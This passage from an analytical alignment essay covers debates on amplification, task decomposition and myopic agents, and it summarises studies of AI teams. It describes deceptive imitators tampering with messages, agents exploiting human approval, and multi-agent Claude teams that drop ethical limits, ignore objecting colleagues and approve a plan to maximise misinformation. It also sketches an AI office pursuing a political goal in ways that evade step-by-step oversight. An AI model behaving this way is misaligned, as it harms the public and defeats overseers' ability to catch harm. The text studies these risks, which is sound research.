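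Yudkowsky is right that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. Christiano's extra condition, if someone could verify it, would rule out a whole that works against people, but a system can meet that condition and still fail to serve the purpose of its goal. In the subscription example, nobody searched for anything harmful, and the company still lost a tool it needed.

### How exact a copy has to be

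The possibility of exact imitation attracted Yudkowsky to amplification. An exact copy of a decent person would be just as decent, whereas training a system on results doesn't ensure that it will be. A developer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as sending mobile phone signals by varying its use of the computer's memory.

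The assurance weakens as the copy becomes less exact. Yudkowsky would trust a copy known to be the same person but slightly less intelligent, but not one that merely seemed human to a human judge, because it could have any flaw that the judge can't detect. He also thought imitating someone exactly was harder than outperforming them. For example, a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku is easier to build than one that plays so much like him that a scholar can't tell the difference. Developers who could build exact imitators would therefore already have systems powerful enough to be dangerous.

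Even a tiny error rate could matter in a very large tree. Yudkowsky imagined one that sends a quadrillion messages, a billion of which offer an opportunity for harmful tampering. A dishonest imitator with a one-in-a-million chance of tampering with each of those would produce about 1,000 harmful messages per run. Comparing its predictions with what real people write would expose it very slowly. He estimated that a million comparisons would reduce the odds in its favour by a factor of only about 2.7, so a thousandfold reduction would take about 7 million. If each comparison takes a day of someone's thinking, that is about 19,000 years of work. Christiano thought better mathematics could cut this to a small number of comparisons for each bad imitator.

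He agreed, though, that perfect imitation wasn't plausible, and said his plan didn't rely on it. He wanted a smarter overseer who could inspect the weaker agent's reasoning and detect hidden side effects, as well as methods for finding the situations where an agent would behave worst. With both, a poor imitator might be incompetent without being dangerous. He acknowledged that these were hard problems, and that he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if either proved impossible.

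Given these replies, imitating good people is not enough to make the system safe. Safety depends on tools for detecting bad reasoning, which would also help developers who train one large agent in the ordinary way. Amplification's own contribution would be a smarter overseer to use those tools, and it can provide one only if splitting questions works.

### One problem that doesn't split

In 2022, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that splitting problems into subtasks mostly doesn't work. He called his piece a rant and said it was deliberately one-sided. He accepted that some problems split very well. On an assembly line, each worker can do one small job without knowing how to build the whole car, and a competitive market divides production among firms that have no contact with each other.

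He argued that a safety plan needs much more than examples like these. If splitting is the main way to keep AI safe, people must be able to split nearly every problem, including subproblems. One exception could make the plan fail. Suppose 95% of problems can be split well and a plan depends on splitting 50 problems. If they are independent, the chance that all 50 can be split well is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

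Besides Ought's relay experiment, Wentworth drew evidence from ordinary business. A business owner who needs a contract knows what she wants but knows little law, and her lawyer doesn't know exactly what she wants. Wentworth expected an owner who was also a legal expert to write a much better contract than the two of them together. People have had this problem for centuries and would pay well for a general solution, but he didn't think anyone had found one. He relied on experience for this argument and gave no measurements.

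One objection is that companies accomplish things no individual could. Wentworth answered that a hundred people get more done in a month than one person because they work a hundred times as many hours. Decomposition requires something stricter, that the group succeed without anyone having to take on a large part of the problem. An engineer in the discussion described teams of about ten people who could design a better device than any one of them. They managed it by constantly explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlapped. They needed that overlap because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm. He thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely.

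Wentworth's point about exceptions is correct for a plan that requires splitting everything. A more flexible plan could leave a problem that can't be split well to one person, or to one closely watched agent, and split the rest. This would sacrifice some safety, but only on that problem. However, someone would first have to recognise that the problem can't be split well, and the subscription review shows how a bad split can produce a finished recommendation with no sign that anything went wrong.

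### Messages that travel well

A large tree could also go wrong because of which answers reach the top. Wentworth imagined a worker low in the tree who ignores the question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the next person up finds this convincing, they pass it on. Even if everyone is trying to help, the messages that get furthest up the tree are the ones people feel they must pass on, whether or not they are true.

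Suppose everyone in a tree asks ten helpers, down to a bottom level of 100,000 people, and one in a thousand of those at the bottom adds an alarming claim. Each of these 100 claims has to get past four people to reach the top. If 99 of them are dull, with a 10% chance of being passed on each time, each has a 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, chance of reaching the top. If the last is gripping, with a 90% chance each time, it has a 66% chance. The person at the top will probably see that claim and none of the others. A bigger tree produces more claims, so the one that gets through is likely to be even more persuasive.

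Wentworth thought the effect would be stronger because people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, and answers presented without that evidence are more likely to be passed on.

A designer could prevent this by allowing workers to return only a number or a choice from a list. That would work for σ⁶(3), but a crew that finds groundwater while digging a metro tunnel must be able to report something nobody asked about, and that freedom also allows false alarms. Experiments would help more, since a test drill would expose a false claim about groundwater, though claims about what a city will want in thirty years are harder to test. Wentworth agreed that he would be much more optimistic about a tree that could run experiments.

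### Copies without office politics

Wei Dai, another researcher in the discussion, thought Wentworth relied too much on the comparison with human organizations. People in a company have different interests, even when most of them are consciously trying to help, but copies working towards one goal need not have different interests. People are also expensive, so companies must economize on coordination, while a tree of copies can always add more coordinators. Dai pointed out that economists' models of why organizations waste effort generally assume conflicting interests, and that most of the waste disappears without that assumption.

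Wentworth replied that credit assignment, working out who or what contributed to a result, is difficult even among people with the same goals. He thought information was at least as important to it as incentives, which economists usually focus on. A factory's managers learn from the price of copper that it has become scarce, and they would need to know this even if everyone in the economy wanted the same thing. He had also worked at start-ups of about 20 people that had plenty of coordination problems, even though the employees mostly shared a goal and didn't try to claim undeserved credit.

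Another participant supported him with an example from the covid pandemic. The people in his shared house trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating rules about visits and takeaway food. They replaced most of the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Nobody had been cheating before, but the charge helped because it let each person weigh a risk to the others without asking all of them.

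Dai accepted the example but thought it missed his point. He argued that working out how much an action harms others takes effort, and a tree of copies can put in almost unlimited effort. Conflicting interests are a separate problem, because they give people a reason to distort the prices. Though sceptical of HCH himself, he asked why shared goals and almost unlimited effort together wouldn't be enough.

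Wentworth had partly answered this in an earlier discussion, arguing that someone who can't tell a real expert from an impressive fraud probably can't tell who would be good at spotting frauds either, so asking more helpers doesn't solve the problem. Similarly, if the person at the top describes her goal badly, the whole tree will work on the wrong goal, and no one below her can correct it. A defender suggested that she pass her question on unchanged to a community of researchers, who would criticise each other's approaches. Wentworth replied that even her original wording is an imperfect substitute for what she wants.

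Shah made a different case for copies, arguing that because every member of the tree is the same model, designers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and use it everywhere, whereas a company has to train every employee. Wentworth found this persuasive but said that if the plan depends on such a method, its supporters should test it on people now.

Dai has the stronger argument about quantity, since copies can do far more checking than a company could afford. But neither a conflict of interest nor a shortage of labour caused the loss of the renewal date. The price comparison was correct, so a thousand more copies checking it against the same instruction would all have approved it.

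### When every member is the same model

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single language-model agents with teams whose members were all the same model and shared one goal. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy advised clients on problems that had led real companies to break the law. One client, for example, was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. In two other tasks, a team of programmers had to recommend news articles or decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and the cheapest or most popular choices did harm.

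With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. The ethics score for the consultancy measured how well a proposal followed the principles that Anthropic trains Claude on. Single agents refused more often, but that explained only about a fifth of the difference. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

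The records show that when managers divided up the work, ethical limits they hadn't written into a subtask tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those assigned to search the web or project profits did only that. When some agents objected, the others didn't reply and left them off later emails. In one news task, an agent that had written a fairly balanced method for ranking articles approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation, and didn't mention that the plan conflicted with its own work.

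The teams ignored objections even though no agent had a salary or a career to protect, which is evidence against the idea that conflicting interests are the main problem. The agents did have roles, however, and a web-search agent that treats its search as the whole job is acting a little like an employee who cares only about one department.

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, did much better on two of the three kinds of task. The table shows how far the team's ethics score fell below the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

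| | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, the newer model improved single agents and teams equally, so the gap between them stayed the same. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for the GPT models they tested. GPT-4.1, for instance, scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. Both Claude models are now well behind the frontier, so the gap may be smaller today. Still, the news result is a reason to test teams directly instead of assuming that a better model will fix them.

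*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews studies of this kind and adds that none of them first established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. A model that scores well alone may have weaknesses that appear only in a team. This weakens the claim that good parts made a bad whole, but it matters less to developers, who will never have perfectly aligned parts either.

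Organization makes a difference too. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which agents speak can greatly change the outcome, even when they all have the same ethical instructions. But Shen and colleagues tried 90 arrangements of their consultancy and found that the gap didn't depend strongly on the structure.

*Artificial Organisations* (2026) takes a more hopeful lesson from human institutions, which don't assume that every member is reliable. The accountant who checks payments usually doesn't make them. The paper proposes giving the agents that do the work and the agents that check it access to different information, and having the system enforce the separation. This might have helped in the news task, where the reviewer deferred to a colleague. But in the subscription review, a checker that saw only the monthly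 prices couldn't have noticed a missing renewal date. A checker should probably see the original goal and the finished work, even if it doesn't see the worker's reasons.

### Whether a powerful objective can be short-sighted

The danger discussed so far is that the whole might serve its goal badly. Yudkowsky also worried that it might pursue a distant goal very well, and that no arrangement of short-sighted parts could avoid this if the task was hard enough. He was objecting to Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), which proposed building agents that care only about their next action.

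Yudkowsky's example was designing a molecular machine whose effects unfold over hours or days. The designer has to choose those effects in advance. Yudkowsky thought this work involves looking ahead, whether it is done by a tree of short-sighted reasoners or by transistors, which don't represent the future at all. A commenter, dxu, arguing from Yudkowsky's position, asked whether every sufficiently powerful objective might be non-myopic, with short-sightedness possible only in toy cases.

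Turner gave a simple argument for part of this. If either of two roads to a shop may be closed and you always arrive anyway, something in your planning must respond to which one is closed. A plan that reliably succeeds over thirty years must likewise respond to many possible obstacles, so something has to consider them.

Hubinger accepted that the work requires reasoning about the distant future. He defined a myopic agent as one whose goal concerns only its own action. An agent whose goal is to give the same transit recommendation as HCH has to think about passengers thirty years from now, because HCH would. But it gains nothing from getting more computers next year or hiding its intentions today, since neither brings today's answer closer to HCH's. Hubinger said he cared about myopia only in the sense of not being deceptive.

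In reply, dxu argued that an agent that copies a powerful planner well will also copy any deception the planner would use, while an agent that copies it badly will lose the ability that made the planner useful. Hubinger answered that developers should choose a planner that doesn't deceive. They would still need the imitator, because an ideal like HCH is far too slow to run. He also conceded that HCH probably isn't capable enough for the hardest tasks. He thought one of the stronger objectives he suggested would give an agent an incentive to exploit weaknesses in human approval.

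Ngo asked why a system trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would most likely produce the wrong goal. His plan also needed tools to inspect a model early in training, before it could deceive anyone, and a way to keep it in the safe class afterwards. He guessed inspection would be the hardest part.

The safe class also drew an objection. Hubinger had pointed to a decision rule as proof that the class exists. Under this rule, an agent assumes that its choices can't affect other agents, so it sees no benefit in deceiving them. Joe Collman, another commenter, thought such an agent would be safe but useless, because it has to simulate people to imitate HCH, and it would assume that nothing it changed in the simulation could alter what those people do.

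The claim that powerful objectives can't be myopic is therefore right that pursuing them takes far-sighted reasoning, but it hasn't been shown that the learner's own goal must be far-sighted. The foresight can come from the overseer's scores, as it did for the learner that waited for 5 points. Moving it there doesn't make it safe, because someone still has to know what the overseer, or the tree in her place, is aiming at.

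### A far-sighted whole made of short-sighted parts

The team that solved the Towers of Hanoi shows that workers who each handle a single move can together reach a result many moves away. By Turner's test, though, the team wasn't pursuing that result, because if someone had glued a disk to its peg, the workers would have kept applying the same two rules and failed.

A different kind of team could pass the test, such as an office of AI workers who each work for an hour, receive a score for that hour's work and remember nothing afterwards. They share a file containing the goal, "get the metro line built", and a list of current obstacles. Each worker takes the top obstacle and suggests or carries out one step towards overcoming it. When a councillor opposes the funding, one worker summarises her voting record, another finds out which voters might desert her, and a third drafts letters to them.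 An ordinary political consultant might do any of these jobs. If the councillor loses her seat and her successor also objects, the office starts again with him.

This office pursues a long-term goal and works around obstacles, even though no worker cares what happens after the hour ends. The goal is in the file and in the rule that sends every worker back to that file. Short-sighted training would not remove the goal, because each worker can earn a high score by doing the next step well.

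The workers are poorly placed to notice the problem, since the one who drafts the letters, for example, may never learn why the office chose those voters. An overseer who reviews one step at a time might approve all three, because summarising a public record is harmless and councils constantly write to residents. To see the problem, she would have to read the file and consider what the steps do together. OpenAI began monitoring whole trajectories for the same reason, although here the trajectory runs through many workers and may not be recorded in one place.

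Such an office does have one advantage over a single agent with the same goal, because its aim is written in a file that people can read, change or delete. A single agent's goal may exist only in its network's weights, where nobody yet knows how to read it reliably. An investigator could also run the office in a simulation, add an obstacle and see whether the work gets around it, then delete the line about the metro and see whether the work stops.

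The advantage could disappear if developers train the office as a team. Mondal and Wang's two web agents shared one reward at the end of each task. If an office received a reward only when the line made progress, its workers could learn, without being told, habits that move the line forward, such as always listing a councillor's weak points. Deleting the file would then no longer remove the goal. Something similar could happen without a shared reward if managers kept the offices that got their lines built and closed the others.
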